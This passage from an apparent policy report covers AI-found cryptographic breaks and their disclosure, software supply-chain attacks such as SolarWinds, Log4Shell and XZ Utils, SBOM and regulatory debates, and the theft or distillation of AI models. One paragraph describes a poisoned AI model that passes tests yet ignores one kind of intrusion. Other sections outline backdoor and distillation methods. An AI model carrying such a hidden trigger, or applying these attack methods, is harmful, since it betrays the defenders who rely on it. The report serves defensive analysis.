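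HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private key is a set of short steps that generates the grid, and an attacker who knows only the public key should find them extremely hard to calculate. The model used a symmetry in the grid that earlier attacks had not exploited, which effectively halved the strength of the keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 divides that work by about 18 billion billion. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code could recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

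Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and coordinated its publication with them, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The designers therefore had weeks to check the mathematics before a researcher posted the attack to NIST's public forum on the day of its release. They withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the post, so NIST did not have to rule on it.

The HAWK disclosure was about as easy as such a disclosure can be, because nobody relied on HAWK. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a single shared key. The attack covered seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and did not threaten the full method.

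### The lattice results and the review group

Anthropic's next results were about methods already in use. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster but may also help an attacker. In June the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices, a simpler relative of the lattices in NIST's standards.

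Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and also shared them with the US government before publishing them on 30 November. By then rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption were spreading online. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members, most of them academics at universities in the United States, Europe and Singapore, serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, inform the people it affects and plan for replacements, but have no authority over standards.

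The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. Members had used AI models to improve the attack before estimating how much computation it needed, which is a fairer test than assessing the first version. The main finding was a quantum algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. For a lattice whose components have size n, if an attack needs 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it needs n^(log₂ n) steps, the number increases only from 2^64 to 2^81.

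The real attack has a large multiplier in that exponent, so it needs far too many operations to be practical at the sizes people use. The group judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The multiplier in the simplified formula would have to be above 15 to reach that figure. Stronger versions of the standards also add components but keep n at 256, whereas the attack gains most as n grows.

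The group nevertheless expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. It also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support. It encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and urged NIST to standardise a wider range of designs. It wanted AI developers to report failures as well as successes, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a method withstood a serious attack or whether the model never tried one.

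Two members of the group, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, had co-written a 2012 paper on structured lattices that the cr.yp.to blog singled out for criticism. Critics could fairly call that a conflict of interest, but few people outside the field could have checked the work in two weeks, and the group's call for alternatives suggests it was not trying to defend structured lattices.

Officials responded quickly. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by 2 December Britain's NCSC had told organisations to continue migrating on the existing timetable. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It asked organisations to speed up their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and wanted cryptographers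 to re-examine how long the older methods will remain adequate.

### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name any methods or give technical details.

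The NSA separately told the operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it told operators to find and remove several methods the government has not approved, including some that secure websites and sign software, though it did not call those methods broken. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster migration the same day, according to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

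Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid, and concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed that the warning was about those papers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

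Security managers have had to plan with incomplete public information. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) contrasts two pieces of public advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, called the matter serious and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and described migration as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Other specialists have guessed at particular methods, but no government has confirmed their guesses. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the methods either in their joint statement of 5 December.

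### Migration deadlines

President Trump set federal deadlines in June, in Executive Order 14412. NIST followed in October with *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Deprecated methods are still allowed, but anyone who uses them accepts a known risk.

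| Authority | What should change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Key exchange in federal agencies' most valuable and high-impact systems | 2030 |
| US executive order | Digital signatures in the same systems | 2031 |
| US executive order | All remaining federal migration | 2035 |
| Britain's NCSC | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| EU member states' 2025 roadmap | High-risk systems | End of 2030 |

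The American dates for key exchange and signatures match their different risks, because only encrypted messages are worth storing to decrypt later. Soghoian notes that NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. The NCSC has not changed its dates, but Whitehouse said they "aren't optional".

Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Specialised equipment and older internal systems will take longer to upgrade. US federal agencies need products that have passed NIST's tests, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the testing queue would be in much better shape if the agency had not recently lost staff.

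### SIKE and Dual_EC

Open review worked well for SIKE, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, based partly on a theorem from 1997, that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and NIST never made the scheme a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so the break did not by itself expose those connections.

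In 2006, with the NSA's encouragement, NIST included Dual_EC in a standard for generating the unpredictable numbers that computers need to make keys. The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a secret number d for which P equals d times Q. The generator multiplied its current state by Q to derive each output, and by P to derive its next state. Someone who knew d could therefore rebuild the point behind one output, multiply it by d to get the next state, and predict every number that followed.

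NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard for years after that warning. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it the following year. The NSA also could not be sure that it alone would benefit from the weakness. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another point, which could let the intruder read protected traffic.

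This history affects how people receive the NSA's current advice. The agency, which also breaks codes, is asking industry to act on a discovery that outsiders cannot examine. Soghoian wants to know whether the NSA was already aware of the weaknesses. Whitehouse called the discovery new but directed to the NSA any questions about who made it, so it remains unclear whether the agency already knew. The methods the NSA recommends are at least easier to trust than Dual_EC, because international teams designed them and outsiders have publicly tried to break them for years.

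### Secrecy, publication and limits on research

There is a good case for withholding a practical attack on a cryptographic method in use, because a full description could help spies for years while the migration continues. HAWK, SIKE and the lattice papers do not refute this argument, since no one depended on HAWK or SIKE alone and no one can run the lattice attack.

But as with software flaws, other developers' models may find the same weakness. More than one AI company has already disclosed discoveries, and a foreign developer a year behind could catch up by the end of 2027, well before the main migration deadlines.

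Officials could publish part of what they know while keeping the method of attack secret. If they named the affected cryptographic methods and key sizes, and said whether an attack needs a quantum computer, firms could decide what to replace first. Naming the methods would tell rivals where to look, though specialists are already searching the NSA's guidance for clues. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA representing the government publicly. A group like the one that reviewed the lattice results could confirm how serious the problem is without publishing the attack.

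The NSA is considering tighter control of AI work that finds weaknesses in cryptography. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post, lists possible rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial AI, and a first look at findings for the agency. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on 7 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. Large technology companies and independent experts object that the controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

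The clearance rule seems especially harmful. Castryck and Decru worked in Belgium, and several members of the review group work outside the United States, so requiring American clearances could exclude the kind of people who find and check these attacks. The rule also would not stop foreign developers from searching for attacks. A narrower rule could require AI companies to notify the government and NIST before publishing a serious attack, but let them consult outside reviewers at the same time. Anthropic did much the same voluntarily in November, and the review took two weeks.

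## Securing the software supply chain

A digital signature proves that an update came from its maker, but not that the maker's own engineers wrote everything in it, so an attacker who gets into the maker's systems does not need to break the cryptography. Customers install the attacker's code themselves, often automatically, and it runs with whatever permissions they gave the product. If 10,000 organisations use the same monitoring tool, one break-in at its maker can give an attacker access to all of them, including some that would have been very hard to attack directly.

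### Four routes through a supplier

The data-centre operator in the earlier example uses a monitoring product that contains a volunteer's log library. An attacker could poison an update by breaking into the software company and adding code to its next release. The attacker could also exploit a hidden, accidental flaw, such as the library's missing length check, which exists in every product that contains the library. A more patient attacker could capture the maintainer's role by stealing the volunteer's password or earning enough trust to take over the project.

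The operator might also download an AI model to sort its security alerts. If somebody has tampered with the model's weights or training data, it could pass every test and still ignore one kind of intrusion. Nobody can read through billions of weights the way a programmer can read suspicious code line by line. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists poisoned data among the methods attackers have already used against AI-based defences.

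AI models are becoming shared components, much as software libraries did. *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief (Brackett, 2026), notes that Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have all built open Chinese models into their products, and that in 2025 downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model's country of origin is not evidence of tampering, but an altered copy of a popular model could spread through thousands of products. The best-documented supply-chain attacks have all been on ordinary code, and they show how far a compromised component can spread.

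### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the company's network by January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They first inserted harmless test code into Orion to see whether anyone would notice. In February 2020 they added a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it out in updates from late March to early June.

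The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. It then collected information about the customer's systems and sent it to the hackers, who decided which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The hackers wanted secrets, but GAO points out that their access would have allowed far more destructive attacks.

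FireEye, a private security firm, found the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the first malicious update. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. Three days later the government formed a coordination group in which the FBI investigated the attackers, CISA helped the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathered intelligence, with support from the NSA.

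After the SolarWinds attack, officials told GAO that sharing information between agencies had often been slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too few records to show what the intruders had done. When hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software a few months later, a similar group brought in about ten companies, which officials said helped to establish the full extent of the attack. The two attacks were too different to show fairly whether bringing in companies improved the response, but the SolarWinds campaign had already shown that a company could detect what the government's own monitoring had missed.

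### Log4Shell

In 2013 the Apache volunteers who maintain Log4j, a logging library, accepted a contributor's feature that let the library fetch information from other computers while writing a log entry. An attacker could abuse this by typing a specially written address into, for example, a website's login box. When the site logged the text, Log4j would download the attacker's code from that address and run it.

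An Alibaba Cloud engineer privately reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers began reviewing a fix five days later, in public, as they usually did. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of a working attack, and Apache hurried out the corrected version the next day. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes it as reasonable to suspect that the company had worked out the flaw from Apache's public test version, though the Board could not confirm this. Within a week of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, so teams that had just finished patching had to start again, up to three times in the same month.

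CISA set up private chat channels for companies and officials. Members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative shared 17 analyses of the threat with it days before publishing them. CISA also kept a public list of affected products, with contributions from outside researchers. On 17 December it gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw.

The Board, a panel of officials and company experts that the government has since dissolved, drew on nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its review. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. That finding is tentative, because victims generally did not have to report attacks and many organisations kept no record of them. The burden of the response is clearer. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 18 people,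 and the effort delayed repairs to other flaws.

The organisations that coped best with the Log4j vulnerability already knew where they used the software. Most organisations did not, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. The Board also concluded that a suitable security expert could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no such expert to ask. Apache's developers did not think automated testing would have caught it.

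The review also casts some doubt on the usual account of China's reaction. The Board could not verify why the industry ministry suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud, because the ministry did not answer the Board's question.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression tool whose library is part of most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements in October 2021. The following spring, other accounts started complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fake. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release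 for the first time.

In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor inside sample files that the XZ project used for testing. Reviewers rarely look closely at such files because they contain raw data. A script that assembled the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. On several common versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library, so whoever held the attacker's key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

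Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was investigating slow logins, discovered the backdoor and privately warned Linux distributors on 28 March, about five weeks after the first release that contained it. Debian, one of the main distributors, withdrew the compromised software the same day, and Freund told the public the next day. The backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora and Debian but not their standard versions yet. CISA worked with open-source developers through its collaborative to assess the damage. It had rehearsed a similar emergency with some of them weeks before.

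In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, written for CISA, Cable and Black credit the software's openness with letting a developer, Freund, catch the attack in time. Openness did help Freund trace the problem, but Jia Tan had worked in public for more than two years without being exposed. The larger weakness was the isolation of the maintainer, Collin. A second, paid maintainer would have made it harder to wear Collin down and might have asked who Jia Tan was.

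### The attack on AI development tools in 2026

The theft of LiteLLM's publishing rights in March 2026, which later affected Mercor, was part of a faster campaign. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised the Trivy security scanner on 19 March and programming tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared the next day. Aqua, which makes Trivy, said the attackers got in because it had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

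Developers often let such tools run automatically with access to their passwords and publishing keys. A poisoned tool can collect those keys, which the attackers can then use to poison the next tool. LiteLLM was an especially good target because it often handles the keys to many AI services at once.

The poisoned versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to CyberExperts. They were built to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for AI services. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the wider campaign might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations, though these are not confirmed victims. Stolen passwords and keys still work after a firm removes the poisoned version, so it has to replace every secret the tool could have read and sometimes rebuild its machines.

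A company that waited one day before installing any new version would have escaped this attack, but it would also be exposed for an extra day to every flaw that an update repairs. Companies could instead delay only routine releases and install urgent security fixes after a quick check, although attackers can also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### What a list of components can do

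A software bill of materials (SBOM) gives the name, version and supplier of each component in a product. Suppose an insurance company uses 300 software products and keeps SBOMs for all of them in one database. When somebody announces that version 2.3 of a logging library is dangerous, the company's staff search the database and find that nine products contain the library and four have the faulty version. The same day, they disconnect those four from the internet and ask their makers for updates.

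The second company has no lists. It scans its own machines and finds two of the four products. The scanner misses the other two because the library is packed inside larger files that it does not open. The company then writes to 120 suppliers, some of which have to ask their own suppliers, and identifies the last product in the third week. Attackers would not wait that long. One company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that scanning for Log4j jumped within two hours of the flaw's publication.

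SBOMs were less useful in practice than this example suggests. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used them, and none reported using one to find Log4j. Suppliers described the same component in different ways and sometimes left out its version, so computers could not compare the lists. SBOMs were still new in 2021, and better tools would remove some of these problems, but a firm cannot rely on an SBOM just because a supplier has sent one.

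Some component lists include only what the maker chose directly and omit the libraries inside those components. A list also goes out of date with the next release. Even a perfect list shows only that a component is present. The product may never use the component's faulty part, and staff then waste time investigating it unless the maker tells them the flaw is harmless in that product.

An SBOM also does not reveal an attack that nobody has discovered. In March 2024 a correct list would have shown XZ Utils 5.6.0, which looked like an ordinary, up-to-date version. That entry would have become very useful only after Freund's warning. SolarWinds' customers already knew they had Orion, so a list would have added little.

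This method works poorly for AI models. A list can identify a model, its version and the libraries that run it, but it cannot usefully itemise training data drawn from billions of web pages, and the developer may not want to disclose the sources. If somebody later proves that 500 of those pages were poisoned, the list does not show whether they changed the model's behaviour. Replacing the pages would not fix the model, so the developer may have to retrain it. For a downloaded model, a more practical check is to confirm that the file exactly matches the one its developer published, although this does not detect tampering before publication.

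### Supplier attestations in the United States

The SolarWinds hack was one reason for President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which led to security requirements for companies that sell software to the government. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies that before using a company's software, they must obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the company follows certain secure practices. A standard form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The practices included protecting the systems on which a company builds its software, which the SolarWinds hackers had broken into.

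The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB ended the requirement altogether. In its memorandum, OMB called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance above real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026).

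Agencies may still use the form and may decide for themselves whether to ask for SBOMs. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for sellers because each agency can now make different demands.

OMB's complaint about the lack of proof is reasonable. The standard form was compulsory for less than two years, companies vouched for themselves, and a company can sign in good faith while a foreign intelligence service is inside its network. The complaint about the burden is weaker. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that the industry group SAFECode did not find the form especially burdensome and was more concerned that it covered only some of the practices in NIST's full framework. Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet that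 framework already. Small suppliers without such programmes may have found the form harder, but their practices most need checking. The neglect of hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement rather than to remove the software one.

CSIS recommends that the government work with companies that know the most advanced AI models to set a new baseline for the software it buys. This would restore a common standard, which might require testing the software instead of a signature.

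### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is requiring software security measures that the United States has made optional. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based, so it also binds American companies. *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw et al., 2026), notes that companies have until now disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary arrangements.

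| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin, including secure design, security updates and SBOMs |

From December 2027 a maker will have to design its product securely and repair flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. It will also have to check the components it takes from others and keep an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components. In the earlier example, the SBOM would include the log library if the software company had chosen it directly, but could omit it if it came inside another component. The maker does not have to publish the SBOM. Serious breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

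The reporting rules already apply. Suppose the software company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting the log library flaw in its monitoring product. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident, such as a break-in at the company that lets an attacker insert malicious code into its updates, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

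The company files all of these through one website, the Single Reporting Platform. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) confirms that the platform opened on the day the duty began. The report goes to a national emergency response team and to ENISA, and the national team passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. The national team may delay wider circulation if it would be dangerous, for instance because no patch exists yet. The European Commission adopted detailed rules on such delays in December 2025. The rules reduce the danger of telling too many people about an unpatched flaw, but the platform, like Gold Eagle's database, could still attract spies.

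A volunteer who publishes a library for free, outside any business, has no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use are "stewards", which have lighter duties than makers and do not face fines. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents only to the extent they are involved in developing the product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable", since their duties start with the main body of the Act in 2027.

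The Act may not cover an AI model that customers use solely through a website, because it generally covers an online service only if a product depends on it. It does cover the same model when it is built into a device or a downloaded program. The reporting duty began in September 2026, too recently to show whether compulsory reporting leads to faster fixes.

### Who pays for shared code

If 1,000 companies use a software library and a $200,000 security audit would save each of them $1,000, the audit is worth $1 million to them together. But no company gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would like the others to pay. The sharing of threat information has the same free-riding problem, but a software library has more users, and it is harder to notice which of them have contributed nothing.

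Large technology companies have nevertheless paid for some of this work. After Log4Shell, six of them pledged more than $30 million towards a ten-point plan for open-source security, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*. In an informal poll, members of OpenSSF, an industry group, said they already spent over $110 million on such work. In 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced another $12.5 million in grants. According to daily.dev's *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5M for Open Source Security*, the money came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and is partly meant to help maintainers handle the surge of AI-generated reports.

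These sums are small compared with the cost of a failure. Assuming staff time costs $100 an hour, the 33,000 hours that one federal department spent on a single flaw in Log4j cost $3.3 million, more than a quarter of the 2026 grants.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites with about 20 founding members, including AI developers, banks and security companies. Its shared response team is meant to send maintainers one confirmed report instead of many conflicting ones, and to help with the repair. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will take on the job itself. That could prevent another attack like the one on XZ, because a known organisation would step in where a tired volunteer might otherwise accept help from a stranger. But Akrites will be able to publish code that thousands of companies trust, so its own staff and systems will attract the same attackers.

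Endor Labs, a security company and founding member of Akrites, said at the launch that developers had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this problem, but its figure is close to the 6 per cent that Moussouris counted for Anthropic's reports. JPMorgan's security chief wanted Akrites to judge itself by how many systems install a patch, which is a better measure than the number of patches published.

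NVIDIA and nearly 40 companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. It plans to build open tools for finding and fixing flaws, particularly in AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent at the start. All three belong to Akrites, so their absence is not a refusal to support shared code. The alliance also promotes open models, and the Linux Foundation announced its membership in a statement called *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. The three absent companies keep their best models closed.

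The US government has mostly organised and advised. The Office of the National Cyber Director has convened a working group on open-source security since 2022 (ONCD, 2024). CISA worked on voluntary security levels with the sites that distribute open-source packages. These sites are a good place to focus because one better login rule protects every project they host, and the poisoned version of LiteLLM reached users through a maintainer's stolen account.

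Brackett wants the federal government to fund independent audits of critical packages and the move of important AI infrastructure to programming languages that prevent common memory errors, such as the one in the imagined log library. CSIS also wants Congress to fund open-source security, with a coalition of companies supplying tools and expertise. Audits are a sensible use of public money because everyone benefits and the cost is limited. The Board's finding about 2013 also supports them, since a single review by the right person might have prevented Log4Shell.

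### Binding duties or voluntary support

Software companies, not the volunteers who maintain open-source code, decide what goes into commercial products and earn money from them. Cable and Black argue that every manufacturer that profits from open-source software should contribute money or developers' time. A legal duty would stop careful companies from losing business to cheaper, careless ones. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* predicts that making firms liable for insecure products would push them to support the projects they use.

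Some evidence suggests that legal pressure gets companies to fix software flaws. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers' data from the Log4j flaw and similar ones. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that this warning led to a lot of repair work. The reports are consistent with the better record of federal agencies that have to meet deadlines for fixing exploited flaws.

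The case against binding rules is that they reward what a company can document. A firm can keep a complete software bill of materials, sign every form and still miss an intruder as skilled as the one at SolarWinds, and the paperwork takes up staff time that could be spent looking for intruders. Fixed rules may also become outdated as AI changes how fast people find flaws. Voluntary groups can change their methods in weeks, and engineers may speak more freely to a group that cannot fine them.

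The weakness of voluntary support is that companies choose what to support and when to stop. They tend to notice a library after it has failed. For example, few people outside the Linux world had heard of XZ Utils before a developer found a backdoor in it in March 2024.

Duties on sellers can also do harm if sellers pass the pressure on to volunteers. Jia Tan's apparent accomplices wore Collin down with complaints about slow work, and a hundred companies with a 24-hour deadline could unintentionally do much the same. The European Act partly guards against this by requiring a maker that finds a flaw in a component to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. That makes it a better model than the American attestations, in which companies had to describe their practices but did not have to share fixes with maintainers. The Act still does not oblige anyone to pay the volunteer who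 has to review the fix, so grants and public funding would be needed even if the United States adopted the same rules.

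## Protecting AI developers from theft of their models

An AI developer could secure every software library it uses and still have a model stolen by a bribed engineer, or copied by customers who train their own models on its answers. A thief may want the model's weights, the developer's training methods, or only the model's abilities, and a defence that protects one of these may not protect the others.

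### Weights, methods and abilities

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately, without paying to train it. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. A thief with the weights of a leading model from that period could have run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the developer could not have monitored or restricted that use.

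Training methods are worth more to a thief who wants to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to this know-how, which includes model designs, ways of cleaning data and cheap techniques for improving a finished model. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power to keep up, and stealing current methods would remove that disadvantage.

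Methods are also harder to guard than model weights. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, but a valuable training trick may take two sentences to explain. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about people, such as employees who say too much at a conference and spies who apply for jobs.

Adversarial distillation uses a model's answers to copy only its abilities. If a rival that makes such a copy publishes its weights, criminals can use them without safeguards, as Meserole warned Congress.

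On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. The figures come from a competitor of all three companies, and they measure how much the companies used Claude rather than how much their own models improved.

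Far fewer thefts of model weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The nearest recent case involving training methods is the March 2026 break-in at Mercor, if unconfirmed reports that project details were stolen are right. However, the small number of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

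### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, security companies and AI developers, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, basic staff training |
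| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
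| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in commercial use |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for national security. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. There are far fewer leading AI developers than that, so such a country could attack all of them without treating any as a special priority. A developer that stops at SL3 is therefore relying on major intelligence services having little interest in it.

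The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 can protect a developer's weights while still letting it serve customers. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. That is enough for more than 100,000 words of answers a second, but an intruder would need 23 days to copy all the weights, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

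The limit would not protect training methods, because a method that can be described in two sentences takes only an instant to send. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting methods through compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires. At their two highest security levels, a developer might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. The limit also would not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the developer's model's answers, because those answers leave through the normal service. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on the number of questions from each account, but a rival with 24,000 accounts can stay under a generous cap on each one.

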